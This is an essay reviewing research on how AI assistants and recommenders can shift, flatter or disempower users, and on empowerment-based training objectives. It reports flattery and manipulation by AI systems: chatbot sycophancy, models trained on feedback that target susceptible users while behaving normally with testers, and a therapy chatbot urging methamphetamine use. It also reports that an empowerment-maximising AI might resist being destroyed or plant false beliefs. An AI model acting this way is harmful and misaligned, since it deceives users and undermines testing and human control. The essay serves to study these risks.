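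The last notion works better for Ana than for Bob. Suppose that without the assistant she would still take her classes but rate each week 5. The assistant is allowed to help with the classes, because the Ana who likes them gains and the Ana who prefers television rates them 2 either way. It is not allowed to switch her to television, because the Ana who likes classes would get 36 points instead of the 60 she would have had without the assistant. In Bob's case, however, the rule does not allow the system to do anything.

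Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to real-time reward. They compare standard training on human feedback to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. A model can then score better by flattering readers or hiding information from them.

These examples prove that each notion can fail, but they do not show how often. Ana also has no direct way in the model to say which changes in herself she would accept. People have such preferences, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes.

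### Why predictable people are easier to please

A system can also perform better when people's choices vary less. Suppose a recommender offers five kinds of film and can predict the exact probability that a person will want each kind tonight. If it can make only one suggestion, it does best by suggesting the most likely kind, so its hit rate equals the highest of the five probabilities.

| | Varied tastes | Narrow tastes |
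|---|---|---|
| Chance of wanting each kind | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Hit rate with one suggestion | 30% | 80% |
| Hit rate with three suggestions | 75% | 90% |

More data about the person with varied tastes would not help if nothing the system can observe predicts what she will want tonight. The system gets 30 hits from her over 100 evenings. Suppose it could narrow her tastes by spending ten evenings on suggestions that work only 20% of the time, and that its suggestions worked 80% of the time afterwards. It would then get 2 + 0.8 × 90 = 74 hits over the same 100 evenings.

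The incentive is much weaker when the system can show several items at once. It disappears if Ana's variety follows a pattern, such as comedies on Mondays and documentaries on Tuesdays, because the system can then predict her choices anyway. A person with narrow tastes may also get bored and leave. If Ana cancels after 35 evenings, the system gets only 2 + 0.8 × 25 = 22 hits, fewer than if it had left her tastes alone.

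In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argued that systems built to maximise clicks make people more predictable in practice. He suggested that this might push people towards political extremes, since those with extreme views are easier to predict. The arithmetic explains why such a system could gain from making people more predictable, but the claim that existing systems have done so is a separate, empirical hypothesis.

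Simulations support the claim that optimising for satisfaction makes people dependent and predictable, under some assumptions. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell trained recommenders on simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. Recommenders that maximised long-term engagement learned to shift those tastes. Penalising shifts that strayed too far from those the researchers considered safe reduced the problem, and the recommenders still got engagement. But the researchers had to decide how easily the simulated users' tastes changed, and real people's tastes may be harder to shift.

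The best field evidence on variety comes from music and podcasts. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz et al., 2020) reports a randomised experiment on Spotify in which people who got personalised podcast recommendations streamed about 29% more podcasts, but the variety of what each person streamed fell by about 12%. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson et al., 2020) found that recommendations worked better for listeners with narrower tastes, as the hit-rate argument predicts. It also found that listeners with broader tastes were more likely to stay with the service, which gives a company that cares about subscriptions a reason not to narrow their tastes.

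Other evidence is less favourable to Russell's hypothesis. In *Exploring the Filter Bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and colleagues found that the range of films a recommendation site suggested to each user narrowed slightly over time, but narrowed less for users who watched what it recommended. In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real YouTube users with automated accounts that followed only the site's recommendations, and found that the automated accounts' viewing was less partisan on average.

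The evidence therefore supports the claim that personalised recommendations can narrow what people consume, but not that they change people's tastes. A Spotify user may stream less varied podcasts because the home page makes one kind easy to find, then return to her old habits when the home page stops promoting it. To test Russell's hypothesis directly, researchers would need to give people the same neutral menu before and after months of recommendations and check whether their choices had become easier to predict.

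### Chatbots that take your side

A recommender can only choose what to show people, but a chatbot can also tell them that they are right. Chatbots tend to agree with users too readily and flatter them, which is called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did, on average. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful behaviour, such as lying about having sent documents.

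For the general advice questions and the harmful statements, these rates count only answers that took a clear side, which excludes more than two-thirds of a typical model's answers. Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) ran the tests from March to August 2025, so the models are also no longer new. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared.

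Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the version that treated their behaviour as justified rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

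In another experiment, participants read advice about an imagined conflict, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but it influenced their judgments just as much. Labelling advice as AI-written may therefore do little to protect people from flattery.

The experiments compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who felt more in the right after talking to the flattering chatbot may have been correct. The title's claim about dependence rests on people saying, after one conversation, that they intended to return, which is weaker than evidence that they came to need the chatbot.

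Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters every other day with one that flattered them, stayed neutral or challenged them. By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than for people with the neutral chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70.

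The researchers had assigned people at random, so there is no reason to think that one group had worse friends. More likely, ordinary company compared less well with a chatbot that always seemed to understand. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with only 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made people expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them, and feel less need to discuss the problem further.

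This looks like a small preference shift of the kind that worries critics, but it is far from isolation. The effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the flattering chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others or make them feel less understood by the people in their lives. But the chatbots forgot each conversation when it ended, and one that remembered its users for years might have a stronger effect.

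People also choose flattery when they have alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots without labels and pick one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, well above the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. Training a chatbot on these choices would make it more flattering, even though nearly half the participants picked a different one.

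### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Because it is rarely clear from a transcript what someone really values, the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will have one of these effects.

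A small model first filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as requests for coding help. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
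| Distorted value judgments | A user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | A user hands over many decisions across different parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues found that the danger was greatest in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in at least one way, compared with about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and below 1% of those on software development. In some conversations about dating, users kept returning to Claude for their next message, and Claude wrote every one for them, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

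Severe dependence on Claude in daily life appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, including some in which people asked whether to shower or eat first. Such cases are rare, but chatbots have so many users that even rare problems occur often. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Small classifier errors can also distort low rates. If 1 in 2,000 conversations is severe, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 of the others, about half of the cases it labels severe are false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, which leaves considerable room for error about which cases are severe.

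They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values. Often they had sent a message that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

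The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that were not their own, since people can disapprove of a message they regret sending. It stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, because people will not mark down a chatbot for a belief they still hold.

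The ratings do not prove that disempowerment caused the approval, because people who already admire Claude may defer to it more and rate it more highly, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. In the same data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Sharma and colleagues could not explain why. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude models, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A shift towards personal topics does not fully explain the rise, because the rate also increased within the riskiest topics.

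Most of these users asked to be told what to say or who was right, and they seldom objected to the answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a robust human desire to defer. If so, a preferentist would have to ask whether users would still want to defer after seeing the consequences.

### Whether training encourages it

High approval would matter most if it shaped the next model. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 artificial prompts, selected from 3,600 as likely to draw disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton had done, the researchers used a preference model to pick the best of several answers, choosing from more answers to imitate harder training.

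Suppose half of the possible answers to a prompt encourage the user to hand over a decision. A random choice will then be disempowering half the time, however many answers there are. With four answers, a judge that avoids disempowering ones whenever possible will still pick one about 6% of the time, when all four are disempowering, while a judge that favours them will pick one about 94% of the time. The ordinary preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, behaved much like the random choice. Giving it more answers to choose from did not much change how often it picked a disempowering one.

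This is evidence against the view that any training on human preferences must make people more dependent. It also means this preference model would do little to protect them. The test is limited because its prompts were not typical and it relied on an AI grader, which was sometimes inconsistent, to decide which answers counted as disempowering. Choosing single answers also cannot show what a model might learn from long relationships with users.

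In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who rewarded it. In one case, a therapy chatbot encouraged a recovering addict to take methamphetamine. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

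Such a model could pass most ordinary tests, because a tester who is not susceptible would see nothing wrong. More safety training and filtering helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers used language models to simulate the users and decided what susceptible users would reward. The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to find and exploit susceptible users if they exist, but not how many real users would give a thumbs up to being manipulated.

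### Whether a longer view would fix it

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and Google DeepMind argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the underlying fault is "alignment myopia", training that concentrates on what people prefer in the moment and neglects what happens to them later. They review possible effects on thinking, relationships, emotions, and identity and agency. For example, rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot can give someone the confidence to have it, but constant affirmation may leave them less able to tolerate disagreement from friends. People who rely on a chatbot to understand themselves may benefit at first but later trust their own intuition less. Other risks include loss of skill and emotional dependence.

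The paper reviews other researchers' work, including the studies by Cheng, Ibrahim, Sharma and their colleagues, so it is not independent evidence for their findings. Some of its larger claims, such as that private comfort from chatbots could weaken public solidarity, are predictions. Denton and colleagues also accept that training is only one of many causes, and that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness for some people.

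Denton and colleagues want developers to use signals that cover whole conversations, months and years, and to balance these against immediate usefulness. Recommender systems show how longer-term signals can mislead. Platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users stayed, but people also stay when they cannot stop using an app. Better measures are expensive because researchers have to follow people with diaries or repeated surveys, and it is hard to tell which changes the AI caused. Denton and colleagues also warn about paternalism, since developers would have to decide whose idea of long-term well-being to use.

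Someone who thinks only preferences matter can agree with most of this and still see no need to add other goods. Developers could ask people to rate advice again after living with its results, and train the AI on those later ratings.

Optimising over a longer horizon works against influence that people come to regret. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. Suppose a clickbait headline scores 8 points once and reduces every later recommendation to 3, while honest headlines always score 6. Clickbait scores higher over one step, 8 to 6, but lower over four steps, 17 to 24. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

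Looking further ahead has the opposite effect when people come to like the change. In Ana's case, demanding evenings score 6T points over T weeks, while switching her to television scores 9T − 12. Switching scores higher only after four weeks. A system that looked one month ahead would gain nothing by changing her, but one that looked a year ahead would score 456 instead of 312. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for systems that add up a person's reactions as they occur. If a permanent shift leads to a higher average reward than the system could get without it, a long enough horizon makes the shift the best policy.

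The ratings of Claude suggest that both kinds of influence exist. Asking people again later would identify more of the messages they regretted sending, but not the delusions they still believed. Using idealised preferences would address the delusions, because a user who knew the facts would not want to be deluded. It would help less with Ana, who may know what happened to her evenings and still prefer television.

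The best preferentist answer is to ask Ana before the change as well as after it. If she would object now to an assistant that made her lose interest in her classes, her own preferences are a reason for the assistant not to do that, and nobody has to claim that classes are good for her. This would rule out most of the covert influence in these examples. It also requires developers to give some weight to preferences that a person may no longer have when the system is scored.

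But the change might happen in twenty small steps, each of which Ana accepts when it comes, though she would have refused the last one at the start. Ruling out every change she would have refused at the start would also stop her from coming to love music she now finds unbearable. Telling these cases apart requires looking at how she changed, including whether she learned something, knew what the assistant was doing and could have refused. A preferentist can require such conditions only if Ana cares about them, or would on reflection, whereas an objective list theorist can require them regardless, because directing her own life includes having a say in what she comes to want.

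## Whether strong help takes away a person's agency

An assistant could reduce Ana's agency without changing her wants if it satisfied them so reliably that nothing depended on what she did. In *Free to Optimize*, another of his fun theory essays, Yudkowsky points out that human helpers leave part of the outcome to the person they help. A friend who helps Ana look for a job can't control every part of the search, so much of the result still depends on her, but a far more intelligent helper might leave her nothing to do.

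### Two ways help can harm

Yudkowsky thinks strong help can disconnect a person's choices from what happens to her, so that the good result arrives whatever she does. It can also weaken her motivation, because she has less reason to make an effort if she trusts that help will come. Some people who grow up with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund have plenty they could do but never find enough reason to do it, though he adds that not every overhelped child turns out this way.

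The loss of motivation depends on what people believe, so a helper might try to prevent it by lying. It could tell Ana that no help will come and then rescue her anyway. Yudkowsky notes that this trick did not work well for the central bankers Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligent AI might lie more convincingly, but he objects to the lie itself, because people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do.

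### A gift of $250 and a gift of $1,000,000

Yudkowsky illustrates how help can break the connection between choices and results by imagining an AI that predicts people very accurately. Suppose it forecasts that Ana will earn $999,750 without help. Its goal is for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest.

Ana seems to have earned all but $250 of her $1,000,000 herself. But if the AI had forecast that she would do nothing all year, it would have given her the whole million, so she would have had $1,000,000 either way. If a different AI gave her $1,000,000 without considering what she would do, and she earned $999,750 on top, the gift would be 4,000 times as large. Yet Yudkowsky thinks it would constrain her less, because every dollar she earned would make her a dollar richer.

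One could object that Ana's future does depend on her, because the AI leaves after paying the $250 and she would have only that money if she then stopped working. Yudkowsky's answer relies on his view of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already put money in a box only if it expects you to make a certain choice. He thinks you should choose as though your choice also settles the prediction. Many philosophers disagree, but the example does not need this assumption. If the AI waits until the end of the year and then makes up the difference, its payment plainly depends on her work.

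| Ana's effort | What she earns | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Low | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Medium | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| High | $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

In a harder version, the AI gives Ana $1,000,000 because it has calculated that this will leave her with exactly $1,999,750. The payment, her work and the total are the same as with the flat gift, but Yudkowsky still thinks this AI constrains her more. He accepts that the value of what Ana did then seems to depend on a calculation inside her helper, though this is an odd thing to care about. If he were trying to cure cancer, he would not mind who found the cure or how, but he does care how he gets his own million, so an AI that respects people's preferences should respect this one.

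A reader of the essay suggested a clearer answer, that Ana's agency depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. An AI aiming at exactly $1,999,750 would have paid her more if she had been lazier, while one that gives a flat amount would not. On this view, two helpers that would act alike in every case are equally good for her, whatever calculations they use. People already think about freedom this way. A guest who happily stays all evening was free to leave only if the door was unlocked. Developers can also test the reader's answer by checking how a helper responds to different amounts of effort.

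### Rules instead of rescues

Yudkowsky takes his remedy from the law. Courts follow earlier decisions even when later judges know more, so that people can predict the consequences of their actions and plan around them. Gravity is predictable in the same way. It does not adjust to anyone's needs, but people can learn how it works and build planes. He suggests that a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise stay out of their affairs. He is not sure that this is the best form of help, but he thinks any alternative should be at least as good.

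Suppose serious illness no longer existed, but no AI stepped in to save Ana from a bad investment. She would be safer than anyone is now, and her decisions would still have consequences. But some people would get hurt in ways that a more protective AI could have prevented.

Good rules have to be stable, but they also have to preserve a difference between the outcomes of trying and not trying. "Everyone ends the year with at least $1,000,000" is a stable rule that anyone can understand, but it gives Ana no financial reason to work unless she can earn more than that.

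Another reader doubted that the rules people want could be simple. Preventing fatal accidents, for example, might take so much intelligence that people would be living under an alien mind disguised as a law of nature. Yudkowsky replied that people need to be able to predict the rules, even if the process behind them is complicated. A judge's reasoning is more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, but people can predict judges because they reason in similar ways. They could not do this with a mind much more intelligent than their own. He thinks present-day law is already too unpredictable, and proposes that one person should be able to read all of it in a month.

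### Measuring power in bits

The difference between the top-up and the flat gift can be expressed as a number. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. They called this quantity empowerment and defined it as a channel capacity:

Empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the present situation, A is what the person does, S′ is the situation that follows, and p(a) is the probability that she takes each action. I is the mutual information, or how much the result reveals about the action that led to it:

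I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | a, s) log₂ [p(s′ | a, s) / p(s′ | s)]

Engineers use channel capacity to measure how much information a telephone line can carry. Here it measures how much information can pass from a person's actions to the world.

With the top-up, Ana has $1,000,000 at the end of the year whatever she does. Both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment over her finances. With the flat gift, each of the four levels of effort leads to a different total. Mutual information is highest when she is equally likely to choose each level, which makes the fraction 1 divided by 1/4 and gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If Ana could also work extremely hard and earn $1,500,000, the top-up would leave her with two possible totals, or 1 bit.

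The measure counts how many different results Ana can bring about and ignores how much they differ. Suppose the AI makes up 99% of the gap between her earnings and $1,000,000. She then ends up with $990,000 if she does nothing and $999,997.50 if she works as hard as she can. The four possible totals are still different, so she still has 2 bits, even though a year's work gains her less than $10,000. Another comment on *Free to Optimize* addresses this with the question of whether the difference in outcomes is in proportion to the difference in effort.

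### Assistants trained to empower people

Empowerment appeals to designers because an assistant can increase Ana's empowerment without knowing what she wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block of code based on a wrong assumption, and the programmer then has to find and fix the mistake.

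Calculating channel capacity for a whole program is impractical, so Ellis and colleagues used predictability instead. If the next few words are easy to guess, typing them gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, and the assistant should type them for her. If they are hard to guess, she is probably making a decision, and the assistant should stop. It learns to suggest the longest continuation for which

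−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

where another language model estimates the probability P, and η sets how much uncertainty the assistant tolerates. With η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability of at least about 80%. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 95% and 40%. The first three together have a probability of 86%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 34%, so the assistant suggests three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

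In tests where a language model played the programmer, this training nearly tripled the success rate on average, compared with training assistants to imitate the next stretch of code. Ellis and colleagues then asked 18 people to work on a programming problem with their assistant and with an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. Fourteen preferred the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, while the untrained version made 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the untrained version, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

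The experiment is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. It did not test whether participants had more influence over the finished program or became better programmers. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what people want to hand over. If Ana phones her mother every Sunday, the call is predictable, but she would not want an assistant to make it for her. A beginner may likewise need to write routine code to learn it.

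In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure power by the goals a person could attain. In their experiment, a simulated human stood behind a locked door in a small grid world. The robot's only objective was to increase the human's power, and it did not know where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

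Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar measure from a list of conditions that they think it should satisfy. A person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over every goal g she might have. C(g) is the probability that she would attain the goal if she pursued it, reduced for delay, and a ζ above 1 gives extra weight to reliable results. Suppose Ana can choose between two certain outcomes. With ζ = 2, she has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two outcomes of its own, there are four outcomes she could aim for and a 50% chance of getting any of them. That gives log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. Channel capacity gives her 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome still reveals which coin she chose to toss.

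This measure also accounts for human mistakes. Offering more options increases channel capacity, but people choose badly from very long menus. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With ζ = 2, this is about six options when β is 2 and 19 when it is 3. Mistakes also give an AI a reason to ask before acting. If Ana gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay is discounted by 1%, asking for confirmation once raises her discounted chance of getting what she meant from 0.89 to 0.96, while asking twice is slightly worse than asking once.

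Increasing people's power can still have unwelcome results. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI would usually let people pause it but would often stop them from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them reach their goals.

The measure also does not discourage dependence by itself. Suppose one assistant makes 1,024 goals attainable for Ana (10 bits) but lets her skills lapse, so that she could attain only 4 (2 bits) without it. Another makes 512 attainable (9 bits) and keeps her in practice, so that she could attain 64 (6 bits) alone. If the AI assumes it will always work, the objective favours letting her skills lapse. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will malfunction. If a malfunction left Ana on her own, a plain average of bits would favour keeping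 her in practice only if that chance exceeded 20%. Their formula gives far more weight to situations where people have little power, so with its weighting parameters set to 1, a chance of about 0.4% is enough.

### When one person's power costs another's

Ana's assistant can affect people it does not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms, which makes it harder for everyone else to plan their work. The assistant can do this without intending to, because its objective gives no weight to what they lose.

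Yang and colleagues generated grid worlds of 25 squares where a user and a bystander each tried to reach changing destinations. An assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers counted how often the bystander had less empowerment than she would have had with an assistant that acted randomly. Each figure below comes from 100 layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and pursue the user's goal |
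|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant had the most abilities. An assistant that pursued the user's goal often froze the bystander when she moved near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated her movements as interference. The assistant trained on empowerment had less reason to freeze her, since its calculations already assumed her movements were random. In another layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed that corner.

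In 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer destinations. The percentages in the table count any loss, however small, and we cannot infer from a grid of boxes how often real assistants will harm bystanders. The experiment does show that an assistant can increase one person's power at another's expense without any instruction to do so. Ana would have more control over her evening if her assistant could always get Tomas to come, but only because Tomas could no longer stay at home.

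### Choices that are not one's own

Having more options does not help someone who never considers them. *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (Perry, 2023) describes a person who keeps seeking out harsh, judgmental friends as a way of winning a parent's love. Kind people may have tried to befriend this person for years without success. Heitzig and Potham's measure would probably miss this problem, because it assesses how well the person would do if she wanted kind friends, and she does not think to want them.

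Channel capacity has a similar gap, because it uses whichever pattern of choices would give the person the most influence, not the choices she actually makes. Suppose Ana has four ways to spend an evening and picks the assistant's suggestion 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. She has 2 bits of empowerment by the original definition, but only 0.24 bits of "effective empowerment", which uses her actual pattern of choices. Ellis et al. and Yang et al. base their methods on effective empowerment.

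But a low score doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. A nurse who turns up for every shift because she promised to is just as predictable, and few people would say she has lost control of her life. We need to know why the nurse and Ana act as they do to tell them apart, and neither version of empowerment includes their reasons.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, write that an AI that helps people do what they intend can also change what they want. In their simulations, an AI's recommendations drastically changed people's goals even when its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. They want developers to treat agency as a separate objective, with its own penalty for losses, so that nobody can trade it away for satisfaction. They also argue that AI systems should increasingly be the ones to judge whether people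 are losing agency. This is uncomfortable because a person who cannot check the AI's judgment then also depends on it to protect her agency.

### What happens to skill and effort

Yudkowsky's concern about motivation is partly empirical. If people practise less because they expect help, they should do worse without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect among experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so another change between them, such as in the patients or the doctors' workload, could have contributed to the drop.

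Teachers may also lose something by delegating work to AI. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a randomised trial with 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey. The researchers gave some of the teachers an AI assistant, which they mostly used to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. These teachers' students found the classes less interesting and enjoyable. Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students of the teachers whose classes had already been doing worse. The researchers suggest that weaker teachers used the AI's material without adapting it, but this is a guess because they did not observe any lessons.

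Studies of students show more clearly how the design of the help matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested AI help with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without it, than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm to exam scores. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports a weaker pattern in a university course on mathematical proof. Students with earlier access to AI scored about 2.6 points higher on homework and an estimated 2.5 points lower on an exam without AI, though the exam difference could have been due to chance.

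Other trials found that students learned more with AI. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students, to ordinary teaching or to teaching that included the company's AI model, Gemini. In the Gemini classes, pairs of students worked with the model in about half of their lessons. After eight weeks, students in these classes were 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a typical student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. Teachers planned the lessons, led discussions and summed up, and Google considers their work as essential as the model's. Students who began with stronger skills gained more.

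*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on assessments, mostly supervised pen-and-paper exams. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI raised test scores by 0.28 standard deviations, and the average across 14 other studies was 0.19. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI help generally makes people less capable.

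The most discouraging of the recent trials took place at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly gave some of 30 instructors an AI tutor for their courses, which had 2,379 students in all. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, and their students were much less active on the university's learning platform. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, but this difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

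But Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that only 14.6% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If the whole drop of 0.29 came from those students, they would have lost about 2 standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe. The tutor may have changed how instructors taught, or the groups may have differed by chance, since there were only 30 instructors. The trial is therefore weak evidence that using an AI tutor damages a student's skills. The students who used it mostly asked for answers, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% of requests were for feedback on their own work.

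Together, the trials suggest that people learn when AI makes them do the thinking and often fail to learn when it does the thinking for them. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students and starts from the premise that AI tutoring can expand only if students use it to reason through mistakes rather than avoid effort. This matters for Ana because she will not necessarily approve more of the better kind of help. Someone who wants a letter in Portuguese by noon will probably be happier with a finished letter than with a series of questions.

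### Achievement without necessity

Even if Ana keeps all her skills, she may have fewer chances to accomplish anything with them. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can create "achievement gaps", where a good result occurs but no person can take much credit for it. These mirror the better-known "responsibility gaps", where a machine causes harm and nobody is clearly to blame.

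Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some result. If an AI assistant writes Ana's report and she approves it, the report may be excellent, but she has done nothing difficult and her competence did not cause it. If the assistant checks her sums while she works out the argument, the report can still be her achievement. Whether an AI does the difficult part therefore matters more than how much of the work it does.

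However, a result can sometimes be a person's achievement even if it would have happened anyway. In 1969, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described someone who makes a decision for his own reasons while a hidden observer stands ready to force the same decision if he hesitates. The observer never acts, and Frankfurt concluded that the person is responsible for what he did even though he could not have done otherwise. Suppose Ana earns $1,000,000 herself, so the AI has nothing to top up. She could not have ended the year with less, yet she earned every dollar. Agency includes being the author of one's actions as well as having the control over results that empowerment measures.

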